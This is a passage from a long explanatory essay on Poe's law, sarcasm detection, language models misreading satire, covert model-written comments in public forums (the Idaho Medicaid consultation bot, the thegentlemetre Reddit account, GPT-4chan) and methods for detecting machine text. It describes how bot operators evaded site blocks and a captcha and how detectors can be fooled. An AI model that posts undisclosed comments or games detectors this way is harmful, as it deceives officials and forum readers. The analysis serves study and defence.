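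Phillips and Milner avoid the word "trolling" for such behaviour, partly because it suggests a performance and so makes the worst cases seem less harmful. In an interview with the media scholar Henry Jenkins about *The Ambivalent Internet*, they called Trump "the Poe's Law president". They argued that nobody can tell whether he believes a given statement, is spreading disinformation on purpose or is just ranting. They said people should concentrate on the result, since it is the same in each case.

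This is good advice for a moderator. A threat frightens its target whether or not the sender was joking, so a rule against threats need not make an exception for jokes. Following the advice also removes the advantage of saying "just joking". But it is less useful to the library board from the earlier example, which needs to know whether its fifty hostile comments came from opponents or parodists.

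Phillips and Milner recognise that ignoring intention also has a drawback, because people with little power use the same mocking, ambiguous style against those with more. For instance, women who wrote sarcastic reviews of a pen marketed "for her" were criticising its maker. Phillips and Milner therefore recommend considering each case separately, including who is mocking whom, which brings back some of the difficulty they hoped to avoid.

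Phillips later argued in *It Wasn't Just the Trolls* (2019) that experience of internet jokes had made some observers worse at spotting sincere extremism. She wrote that reporters who had grown up around trolling saw swastikas on 4chan and assumed they meant nothing. Familiarity seems to have helped students in the Colbert study, where Colbert was still joking, but it can mislead once sincere people adopt the same style.

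### Irony poisoning and unsettled intentions

"Irony poisoning" is a supposed process in which people repeat hateful jokes so often that they come to believe them, or can no longer tell whether they do. The term became widely known in 2018 through reports about a German man who tried to set fire to a house where refugees lived. According to a description quoted in Diggit Magazine, he and his friends began by ironically addressing each other as "mein Führer" in messages, and over time appeared to lose track of the difference between trolling and real hatred.

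The evidence that the jokes cause the change is weak. The account of the German case was put together after the crime, and it can't show whether the jokes changed the man's beliefs or whether he already held them and gradually stopped hiding them. It also leaves out everyone who exchanged similar jokes and never became violent. *Schrödinger's Joke* (Stoner, 2023) calls memes shared as inside jokes a key tool of radicalisation, but it draws on existing research and doesn't measure anyone's beliefs.

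Larger studies have not closed this gap. *Memes, humor, and the far right's strategic mainstreaming* analyses 1,200 memes from German-language far-right channels on the messaging service Telegram. Such an analysis can show what far-right groups post but not how it affects readers, and the paper acknowledges that little is known about those effects. Researchers at King's College London examined irony in movements as different as American abolitionism and the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that grew up online, and argue that irony can turn propositions into convictions. Since their examples include campaigners against slavery and racism, irony may strengthen commitment to any cause, rather than pushing people towards hatred in particular. Testing for irony poisoning would mean following people over time and recording what they believed before they started joking. Until someone does that,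 irony poisoning remains unproven as an explanation of extremism, though it plausibly describes some individuals.

Even so, the idea exposes an assumption in Poe's wording, which contrasts a parody with "the genuine article" as though every author knew which of the two they had written. Someone halfway through the change that the German case suggests might not know, and a winking smiley can't signal an intention the author doesn't have.

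Shared images raise a related problem, because people post the same image with different intentions. Phillips and Milner describe a Facebook fan page for one of the Columbine High School murderers, where in 2015 someone posted his photograph with animated hearts added. Andrew Ryan Rico, who studied such images, thinks they let fans express sympathy and attraction, but concedes that some may be ironic or mischievous. A similar group of "fans" formed around the gunman who attacked a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. After BuzzFeed drew attention to them, other people joined in to provoke a reaction, and it then made little sense to ask whether the fandom as a whole was sincere.

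### Learning sarcasm from "/s"

While some writers were deliberately making their intentions harder to read, computer scientists were training software to detect sarcasm. They needed a large number of comments that the writers themselves had labeled as sarcastic. They could find these on the forum site Reddit, where many users end sarcastic comments with "/s". This tone marker imitates the closing tag that ends formatted text in HTML, the language of web pages.

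Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, built their collection from comments posted between January 2009 and April 2017. They labelled a comment sarcastic if it ended in "/s", and then tried to remove mislabelled comments:

1. They kept only comments by people who had used "/s" in the same month or earlier. Other writers might not know the marker, so its absence from their comments would mean little.
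2. They ignored any "/s" in the middle of a comment, since the writer might be discussing the marker or web code.
3. They discarded everything posted beneath a sarcastic comment, because people often reply to sarcasm with more sarcasm and rarely mark it.

This left 533 million comments, of which about 1.3 million, or 0.25%, carried the marker. The researchers checked 500 marked and 500 unmarked comments by hand and found that 1% of the marked ones were mistakes and 2% of the unmarked ones were clearly sarcastic. Because unmarked comments are far more common, that 2% implies about eight unmarked sarcastic comments for every marked one, even among people who know the marker. The estimate is based on only ten comments, so the true ratio might be anywhere from about four to fifteen.

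Khodak and colleagues tested whether software could tell which of two replies to the same comment had been marked as sarcastic. Five people did the same task on 100 pairs from all subreddits and 100 from the politics subreddit.

| Method | Correct, all subreddits | Correct, politics only |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Software counting single words | 73.2% | 75.9% |
| Software counting words and word pairs | 75.8% | 76.5% |
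| One person, on average | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| Majority vote of five people | 92.0% | 85.0% |

The word-counting software is a simple classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. During training it gives each word or phrase a weight. It then adds up the weights in a comment and converts the total, z, into a probability of sarcasm, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). "Obviously" had a weight of 1.79, which multiplies the odds of sarcasm by about six, and "clearly", "totally" and "how dare" also raised them. The smiley, Scott Fahlman's joke marker, had become evidence against sarcasm. Its weight of −1.37 cuts the odds to about a quarter, perhaps because people who have already added a smiley see no need for "/s".

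Such a classifier learns which words people use when they are being sarcastic on Reddit, but not what a comment means. The library comment contains none of these words, so the classifier would have little basis for judging whether it is sarcastic.

The thread and the author's history can help when the wording alone doesn't show whether a comment is sarcastic. "Great, another library" is probably sarcastic in reply to a story about a tax rise, but probably sincere in reply to an appeal for donated books. A person who has defended libraries in fifty earlier comments is unlikely to have turned against them. Khodak and colleagues included the preceding comments and the author's name for these reasons. Among later papers, *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018) concentrates on the thread, and *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) on the author. *A Report on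 the 2020 Sarcasm Detection Shared Task* (2020) describes a competition that used entire preceding conversations from Reddit and Twitter, a kind of evidence that Aikin's PL3 does not cover.

However, the labels have a bias that more context cannot remove. People add "/s" when they fear that readers will miss the sarcasm, and leave it out when they think it is obvious. Kruger and colleagues' e-mail experiments suggest that they will often be wrong. Sarcasm that its author thought was obvious but readers missed is what Poe warned about, and this collection counts it as sincere. Software trained on the labels therefore learns to make the same mistake as the fooled readers. The hand check could not fully correct for this, because the checkers counted only comments they found clearly sarcastic.

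The pairs also make the task look easier than it is, because half of the comments in them are sarcastic. If the hand check is right, only about 2.25% of all the comments are sarcastic. At that rate, if a classifier caught 90% of the sarcastic comments and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, only about 17% of the comments it flagged would be sarcastic.

### Language models on sarcasm and satire

Language models are trained on far more than Reddit comments and can use the meaning of a sentence as well as its vocabulary, but their results on older collections of sarcastic posts are modest. In *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025), OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini was correct on 70% to 77% of items in three collections. Its average score fell slightly with each of two more elaborate prompting methods.

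Some of the errors may come from the collections. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, reuses the Reddit comments and notes that many make sense only with the image or article being discussed. Its developers removed comments that were shorter than 100 characters or had no reply, leaving 679 of 64,666. They then asked models to judge three comments at a time.

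Two tests from 2026 appear to conflict on how well language models detect sarcasm and satire. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on sorting 1,000 short posts about academic research into categories such as praise, criticism and sarcasm. The best of the cheap models agreed with the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time, although one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored only 4% on the hardest sarcasm. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell satirical sentences from factual ones on Romanian news sites. On the original Romanian, GPT-5 mini scored 71.3 out of 100 and the newer GPT-6 Luna 68.1. On a smaller set in which words from another language replaced some of the Romanian, GPT-5 scored 61.1 and GPT-6 Astra 58.3.

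These scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two categories. F1 for a category is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's labels for that category that are right and R is the share of true cases that it finds. Tossing a coin would score about 50, so the best models were much closer to guessing than to a perfect score.

The choice of texts explains most of the difference. Two language models wrote the posts for Haman's study, and Haman kept a post only if three leading models, including those two, agreed on its label. This produces clear labels but removes the posts readers would argue about. Haman acknowledges that the results apply to clearly classifiable cases, and cites a 2025 study by Bojić and colleagues in which neither people nor models judged sarcasm reliably.

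By contrast, Smădu and colleagues used single sentences with the names of people, places and organisations removed, so a model could not tell when a quotation was absurd because of which politician had said it. Their mixed-language set is also small, with 391 sentences derived from at most 50 originals. Given these limits, GPT-6 Astra's score of little better than chance does not show that it is generally poor at understanding satire. Still, the test reasonably resembles reading an anonymous comment without its thread, and newer models did no better on it than GPT-5. GPT-5 mini also labelled more than a quarter of the factual sentences in the larger mixed-language collection as satire.

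Training on the task helped more than using a newer general model. After Smădu and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B, an openly available Google model, on their examples, its score on the mixed-language set rose from 61.8 to 72.6. *WISE* (2025) reports that a much smaller trained model correctly classified 87.6% of 20,000 examples as satire or fake news. Such scores can mislead, because a model may learn the habits of particular publications, which are little help in judging a stranger's comment. Smădu and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which satire detectors relied on signs of the source instead of the satire itself.

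### Glue on pizza

A language model can repeat a joke as fact to people who never saw the original. In 2024, soon after Google began placing AI-written answers called AI Overviews above its search results, some of them recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in language models, attributes the advice to joke posts on Reddit and articles in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google's model summarises a handful of search results, and it apparently treated these jokes as serious advice.

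Earlier systems of this kind usually searched small, vetted collections. A system that searches the whole web has to distinguish serious pages from the rest. *The SMeL Test* notes that people do this with simple clues, such as who published a page, how it is written and whether it refers to reputable sources. Google's remedy was narrower. In July 2025, more than a year later, it was still showing no AI Overview for the searches that had caused the embarrassment. This prevents those answers but does not show that the model had become better at recognising jokes.

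*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, includes a check for a similar mistake. Its developers collected satirical questions and answers, then asked models the questions as if they were serious. Some questions assume something that never happened, such as a council billing residents for their childhood reading, and a model fails if it accepts the premise. Others are sensible questions whose collected answer is a joke, such as how to keep cheese on a pizza, and a model fails if it repeats the joke as fact. A model that passes could still repeat a joke from search results it had just been given, so the test doesn't measure how often AI search makes this mistake.

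When someone misreads a joke on Reddit, other users can point out the mistake in the thread. Someone who receives the same joke as a search answer sees neither the thread nor the subreddit, and may have no reason to suspect the advice began as a joke.

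## 2019 to 2022: the first language-model comments in public forums

In October 2019 a US government agency invited comments on a health insurance proposal, and more than half of those it received came from a language model. Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, had submitted them to show that this was possible. Over the next three years model-written comments also appeared on Reddit and 4chan, and nobody had told readers that a model wrote them.

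### A consultation in Idaho

Weiss had studied how advocacy groups influence legislation and had learned how much they valued online public comment periods, according to the Harvard Gazette (2020). He realised that a bot, a program that posts automatically, could flood the comment forms. Bots had already done so in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its internet rules. Most of them came from templates in which software swapped words for near-synonyms, so researchers could later trace them by their shared structure, whereas a language model can write comments without a template.

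*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how Weiss targeted Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He used the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. He trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states, after changing the names of places and governors to Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000 and kept the 1,001 that seemed most coherent and relevant.

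Weiss's bot submitted these comments over four days, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments in the consultation. After 897 submissions the website stopped accepting connections from his computer, so the bot sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss could not tell whether the agency or a contractor had blocked him. He had added a short tag to each of the bot's comments so that officials could find them, and he withdrew them all on the first working day after the consultation closed.

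Many of the comments opposed the plan with sensible arguments, and some described invented personal experience. One was written as if by someone who had been a social worker for over 35 years. Officials consult the public partly to hear from people with such experience, so these comments could have misled them more than comments that only gave an opinion.

Weiss then tested whether people could identify the bot's comments. He recruited paid volunteers online and kept the 108 who passed a preliminary test containing some obvious machine text. Each judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 by the bot and 50 by other people, and on average they were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged 69% of the bot's comments and 67% of the human ones to be human. One of the bot's comments claimed to be from a "physician and health educator", and nobody who saw it suspected that a bot had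 written it. Most of those who saw a human comment beginning "[Insert Comment Here]" thought it was the bot's. The bracketed text was apparently a form-letter instruction that the author had forgotten to delete.

The phrase "cannot be distinguished" in Weiss's title is a stronger claim than this result supports. The judges spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, and Weiss had already discarded about half of the model's comments that he read. The test is therefore less informative about GPT-2's typical writing than about what someone running a real campaign could achieve, since they could also discard the bad comments.

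### An account that answered too fast

In autumn 2020 an account named thegentlemetre used GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to answer questions on r/AskReddit, a section of Reddit with over 30 million users. It did so for more than a week, posting once a minute according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020).

The bot was discovered because it posted so quickly. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* quotes a user who asked how anyone could post "so many large, deep posts so rapidly". Philip Winston, a software engineer, looked into the account, thought the writing resembled GPT-3's and raised his suspicion on a forum about the model. Another user there recognised the style of an app named Philosopher AI, and some of the answers contained the stray label "Phil. AI:". The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed the source.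 He told Gizmodo that the account's operator had reverse-engineered the phone app to get round its captcha, a test meant to keep bots out.

Many people had replied to the account as they would to a person. When someone asked formerly suicidal users what had helped them, the account posted that parents, teachers and friends had kept its author alive. The answer received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies. Other answers were odder, such as one about a purchase made to keep up with the Joneses, which began, "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans."

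The Independent reported that more than a week passed before anyone realised that the account thegentlemetre was a bot, but Gizmodo found plenty of threads in which users had said so. Other users may have kept replying sincerely because they never saw those warnings. After its exposure the account posted a few single-sentence replies, which Gizmodo guessed its owner had typed by hand. If so, readers who had learned that the account was a bot would have mistaken a person's comments for generated ones.

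### GPT-4chan

The third case took place on /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The Next Web calls the board a bastion of hate speech and far-right extremism, while Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, emphasises its "trollish language" and calls 4chan a trolling space. Both descriptions fit, and since everyone there is anonymous, readers often can't tell sincere posts from jokes. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, further trained GPT-J, an openly available model, on 134.5 million of the board's posts, covering three and a half years. The training data included both sincere posts and jokes, without labels to distinguish them.

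Kilcher's first bot posted under a Seychelles flag and soon had thousands of messages on /pol/. Users opened threads to work out who was behind them. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that some blamed a government agent or a team of people. Others suggested a bot, but were told that a bot would not respond like that. The best clue was a large number of empty replies. People on /pol/ often post a picture without any text, and the model had learned to leave the text blank but could not attach a picture.

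Kilcher switched the bot off after 48 hours, by which time many users had identified it as a bot. Most had not noticed that nine more of his bots had been running for the previous 24 hours. Together the bots had written over 15,000 posts, more than 10% of the board's total for that day. He adjusted them and ran them for another day, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Users kept accusing one another of being bots after he stopped.

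The nine other bots probably escaped notice because none was as conspicuous as the prolific poster from the Seychelles. But nobody knows how many readers thought a person had written any of the posts. The Gradient (2022) reports that Kilcher first planned a paper treating the project as a kind of Turing test but abandoned the idea. He later called it a "prank" and argued that people on /pol/ expect bots and bad language anyway. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the project.

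Fooling people in a fast-moving forum may not require a good model. One user who replied to *This is the worst AI ever*, Kilcher's announcement on Reddit, recalled a much simpler bot on the chat network EFnet. It picked a rare word from someone's message, searched old chat logs for another human-written message containing that word, and posted it as a reply. The user wrote that dozens of people were convinced the bot was a real person.

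### What readers look for

Two sets of experiments from these years measured readers' judgment more carefully. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 people to rate five passages each on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes of at least 100 words. Each participant saw a mixture of human text and text from either GPT-2 or GPT-3.

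Participants were right 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time when it came from GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Unlike Weiss, the researchers did not select the most convincing passages, which may be why their participants beat chance on GPT-2 and his did not. In the GPT-3 groups, people guessed "human" about two times in three and chose one of the two "definitely" ratings about half the time. They were almost as confident as people in the GPT-2 groups.

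Participants often gave contradictory reasons for their judgments. Some cited spelling mistakes, formality or clarity as signs of a person, while others cited the same features as signs of a machine. GPT-3 wrote one story about a pirate who wished to be at home with his wife and son, and one participant was sure that a machine would not understand that wish. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 people. The most effective kind, which gave people three practice passages and explained the answers, raised accuracy to 55%.

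Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied text closer to an online comment, the short self-descriptions in job, dating and holiday-rental profiles. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read profiles written by people and by language models. In the three main experiments, they identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers didn't help much, and neither did telling them after each guess whether they were right.

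However, participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would explain, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas. To find these ideas, the researchers compared the features that made people suspect AI with those that were actually more common in AI text.

| Feature of the profile | Effect on participants' guesses | What it actually indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 8% more likely to guess AI | 47% more likely to be AI |
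| Nonsensical content | 10.5% more likely to guess AI | 23% more likely to be AI |
| Grammatical problems | 5% more likely to guess AI | 15% less likely to be AI |
| Long words or rare word pairs | More likely to guess AI | More likely to be human |
| First-person speech or family topics | More likely to guess human | No significant difference |

A writer who knows about these mistakes can exploit them. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles people would take for human, then used it to select AI-generated ones, without needing to improve the model that wrote them. In new experiments, participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written.

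This helps to explain the earlier cases. Thegentlemetre's answer about suicide was in the first person and mentioned parents, and one of Weiss's comments worried about a diabetic parent and a daughter with high blood pressure. A model can produce such details as easily as any other text, even though they seem to come from a real person's life. However, these participants judged dating profiles and recipes, not forum threads, and they couldn't see an account's other posts or ask it a question. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found that experienced readers could do far better.

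### Poe's law restated for AI text

There seems to be no accepted version of Poe's law for AI-generated text, although people make similar claims without using the name. Weiss's title is one such claim. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) comes close to making another when it states that neither people nor detection software can separate human from machine text "with certainty". Aikin's three versions of the law are a useful model for sorting such claims by strength.

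| Aikin's version | Claim about parody | Counterpart for AI text |
|---|---|---|
| PL1 | Readers consistently mistake parodies for sincere statements | Some readers mistake AI-generated comments for human ones |
| PL2 | Every parody has an equally extreme sincere equivalent | Every AI-generated comment has a human equivalent |
| PL3 | Content alone cannot distinguish parody from sincerity | Content alone gives no evidence of whether a person or a model wrote a comment |

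AI text sometimes fools readers, and the replies to thegentlemetre would be enough to prove it. The known cases don't show how often this happens, because they include only bots that somebody noticed or whose operators confessed. A bot that fooled everyone and whose operator never confessed would be missing. The letters on Landover Baptist's mail page have the opposite bias, since they overrepresent people who missed the joke.

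The claim that bot comments have human equivalents is plausible for single comments, especially short ones, but much less plausible for whole accounts. Weiss's bot wrote, "I support Governor Little's efforts to overhaul Idaho's Medicaid program," and many residents could have written the same. Each answer by thegentlemetre may also have resembled something a person would post, but the account produced several paragraphs a minute for a week, which no person does.

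The text of a comment could give some evidence of whether AI wrote it, at least with the models of that period. Even if every AI comment has a human equivalent, some kinds of comment can be more common in one group than the other. Jakesch and colleagues had separate readers label AI and human profiles without guessing who wrote them. These readers called 12.7% of the AI profiles repetitive, compared with 7.1% of the human ones. At those rates, if half of all profiles are AI-generated, about 64% of those labelled repetitive will be AI-generated. If only 5% are, the figure is about 9%. This evidence is too weak to justify accusing a stranger. A simple rule based on repetition and nonsense correctly identified the source of 58.8% of profiles, a higher share than participants managed when asked directly.

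### Where the comparison with parody fails

Parody confuses readers when it is so extreme that they wonder whether anyone could mean it, as with the comment about legalised theft. AI text usually looks ordinary, so readers may never wonder whether it is sincere. Weiss's judges knew that some of the comments came from a bot and still took most of those for human writing, and an official reading consultation responses would have had less reason to be suspicious. GPT-4chan is only a partial exception, because its posts were vile but vile posts are ordinary on /pol/.

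Parodists and covert bot operators also have different aims. Most parodists hope that readers will eventually get the joke, and many leave clues, such as Landover's link to a shop selling atheist T-shirts. A covert bot operator succeeds only while nobody notices. The stray "Phil. AI:" labels and the empty replies on /pol/ were accidents that later operators can avoid. It is therefore reasonable to ask parodists to add a winking smiley, but if bot operators were asked to label their comments, mostly those with nothing to hide would comply. Some people fall between the two groups. Weiss tagged his comments and Kilcher made a video about his, but only after their readers had been deceived, and the "Poe-Trolls" on atheist blogs did not want to be recognised at all.

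AI text may also contain traces that parody lacks. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that model text is more grammatical than human text, uses slightly shorter words and contains more of the most common word pairs. Readers tend to assume the reverse. Software can count these features across a long text. Jakesch and colleagues cite research suggesting that the methods that make a model's writing more convincing to people also leave statistical oddities that machines detect easily. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) compares this to a forged Dalí, which may differ from a real one in ways most gallery visitors would miss.

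A parody and a sincere comment need not differ in any comparable way, because one person can type the same sentence in either spirit. PL3 may therefore be closer to the truth for parody than its counterpart is for AI text. But software needs enough words to count. One real comment in Idaho's consultation read, in full, "Please NO restrictions." Slightly more than half of Weiss's judges attributed it to the bot, and if the bot had written the same three words, no analysis of the text could have shown the difference.

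## 2019 to 2024: how software detects machine-written text, and the limits proved for it

In tests by Clark and colleagues, readers did no better than chance at identifying GPT-3's writing. Software, unlike those readers, can calculate how likely a language model would be to choose each word of a text. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers built several kinds of detector on that calculation. Others trained software on labelled examples, or changed how a model chooses its words so that they could recognise its text later.

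### Perplexity and word ranks

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. To calculate it, a program records the probability the model gives each word based on the words before it. Suppose a text begins "The library" and continues "is closed today", and the model gives these three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The typical probability per word is the cube root of their product, 1/64, which is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. If the text continues "is purring today" instead, and "purring" has a probability of 1/4,000 while the other two probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 40.

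The perplexity of L words with probabilities p₁ to p_L is exp(−(1/L) Σ log pᵢ). Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity because the model mostly selects words it has given a high probability. People use improbable words more often. The simplest detector therefore flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) uses the same predictions but displays them word by word. At each position, it ranks all the words the model could have chosen and colours the actual word green if it was in the top 10, yellow if it was in the top 100, red if it was in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. A story that GPT-2 wrote about unicorns had no purple words and very few red ones, while a New York Times article had many more of both. Across the paper's samples, human writers used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the generated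 texts did.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested the display on 35 university students, who judged five texts without colours, received a brief tutorial and then judged five more with colours. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Since the coloured texts always came second, practice and the tutorial may explain some of the gain. The method also depends on the generating program favouring likely words. A program could pick unlikely ones more often to avoid detection, but its text would become less coherent. Later researchers dropped the colours and turned the ranks into a single score.

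### DetectGPT and Binoculars

A low perplexity may have more to do with the subject than the author, since a notice about opening hours is predictable whoever writes it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, therefore compared each text with slightly altered copies of itself:

1. A second model removes random pairs of neighbouring words, about 15% of the text in all, and fills the gaps with words of its own. It makes up to 100 such copies.
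2. The model suspected of writing the text calculates the log-probability of the original, log p(x), and of every copy.
3. The program subtracts the copies' average from log p(x). If the difference is large, the suspected model probably wrote the text.

A model tends to produce wording that it scores as more probable than close alternatives, so most changes to its text make the text less probable. A person's wording isn't chosen by the model's probabilities, so a change may make it more or less probable. With invented numbers, a machine-written comment might have a log-probability of −60 while its altered copies average −72, a difference of 12. A person's comment might score −85 while its copies average −86, a difference of 1.

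Mitchell and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On fake news articles generated by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT scored 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind.

DetectGPT worked best when the same model had written the text and calculated the probabilities. A forum moderator rarely knows which model to suspect, and at the time OpenAI did not give outsiders these probabilities for ChatGPT. Scoring 100 altered copies of every comment also takes a lot of computation. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) describes DetectGPT's procedure as "perturb, score, compare" and proposes a more efficient replacement.

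A detector can also misjudge a text because it doesn't see the prompt that produced it. Any model asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist will write improbable combinations of words. A detector that sees only the answer will measure a high perplexity and attribute the text to a person. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this "the capybara problem". It matters particularly for parody, because if someone asks a chatbot for an absurd attack on public libraries, the absurdity will make the result look more human to a simple perplexity test.

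The detector that Hans and colleagues built, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity by a second quantity, the log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions at each position are to the other. The second quantity estimates how much surprise to expect if a machine were writing on the same subject:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity of the two models

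Human text has an average Binoculars score of about 1, and the detector flags any text that scores below 0.901. It correctly flagged a GPT-4 paragraph about the capybara that had an unusually high perplexity but a Binoculars score of 0.73. On news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging only one human text in 10,000, even though it had not been trained on ChatGPT's writing.

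However, Hans and colleagues tested ordinary machine text, not text from people trying to avoid detection. Binoculars also missed much of the machine text in languages that its two models handled poorly. It flagged three of eleven famous texts, including the US Constitution, because these texts appear so often in training data that language models can predict almost every word. A forum user who pastes a well-known speech could trigger the detector for the same reason. Detectors of this type remain in use, mainly as free tools and as baselines in research.

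### Classifiers trained on examples

Developers build a trained classifier by collecting human-written and machine-written texts, labeling them, and adjusting a language model until it gives high scores to the machine-written ones. The sarcasm software trained on "/s" learned in a similar way, but it started from word counts, whereas a language model already contains a great deal of information about how words fit together.

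The developers of GROVER, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, thought that the best detector of a model's text was the model itself. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) reports that later results contradicted them, because many researchers successfully detected generated text with RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text. OpenAI trained RoBERTa-based detectors on millions of GPT-2 samples.

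These classifiers do well on text that resembles their training examples and often badly on anything else. Mitchell and colleagues found that OpenAI's detectors roughly matched DetectGPT on English news, did much worse on English scientific writing and failed completely on German. On text from GPT-3, the larger OpenAI detector scored 0.92 for news, ahead of DetectGPT's 0.84, but only 0.71 for answers to medical questions, where DetectGPT again scored 0.84. Forums contain slang, quotations, several languages and arguments on many subjects, so a classifier trained on news articles may be unreliable there.

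OpenAI tried again after the release of ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 31 January 2023) describes a classifier trained on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. The AI texts came from many models, including other companies'. On a set of test passages, the classifier caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If 5% of a forum's comments were AI-generated, only about 13% of the comments flagged by a detector with these rates would be AI-generated.

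OpenAI warned that the classifier was "very unreliable" on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, and the comment about legalised theft has only 138. It also warned that the classifier could be confidently wrong about writing unlike its training data. On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy. The withdrawal is better evidence about one early product than about whether detection is possible. Binoculars appeared six months later with far better results, though on longer documents. Most commercial detectors are still based on trained classifiers, which their developers have to keep retraining as language models change.

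### False positives on non-native writers

A detector can have a low false-positive rate overall and still be unfair to one group. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as machine-written. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. On 88 essays by American eighth-graders, the average was 5%.

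Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to perplexity. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, which makes the next word easier to predict and so lowers perplexity. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. The two groups of essays also differed in age, country and task, any of which could have contributed, but a second experiment supported the perplexity explanation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

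The detectors became less likely to flag the TOEFL essays after an AI had rewritten parts of them. Liang and colleagues point out that non-native writers might therefore have to use AI to avoid being accused of using it.

The study was small, as its authors acknowledge, and most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already four years old. Hans and colleagues later tested Binoculars on essays from a website where English learners ask for help with their writing. It correctly identified 99.67% of the essays as human, both in their original form and with the grammar corrected. This shows that a detector can use perplexity without flagging most non-native writing, perhaps because dividing by the cross-perplexity allows for simple language as well as for strange subjects. It does not show that other detectors have overcome the problem, or that Binoculars would do as well on the TOEFL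 essays.

Detectors may still wrongly flag other groups more often. In 2024 Google's researchers listed higher false-positive rates for non-native speakers among the known weaknesses of detectors that analyse finished text. The high false-positive rate on Kazakh text described earlier also suggests this risk. A moderator would need to test a detector on writing by the kinds of people who post in the forum before trusting its average error rate.

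### A secret list of green words

Instead of searching for accidental differences, a developer can add a deliberate one. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers don't notice but software can find. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that repeats the following steps for every word:

1. The program converts the previous word into a number and uses it to start a random number generator.
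2. The generator divides the model's whole vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division looks random, but anyone with the same generator and settings can reproduce it.
3. The program raises the scores of all the green words by a fixed amount, which makes them more likely.
4. The model selects its next word using the new probabilities.

The model can still use a red word when it is clearly the best choice. After "Barack", for example, the model will almost always write "Obama", even if that name is on the red list. A stricter version that forbids red words would prevent this and spoil the text.

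To check a comment, a program reconstructs the lists and counts the green words, without needing the model. If T is the number of words, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, an unmarked text should contain about γT green words. The test measures how far the actual count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by chance. With half the vocabulary on the green list, a 25-word comment should contain about 12.5 green words. If it has 18, z is 2.2. A 200-word text with 144 green words has the same share, 72%, but its z is 6.2.

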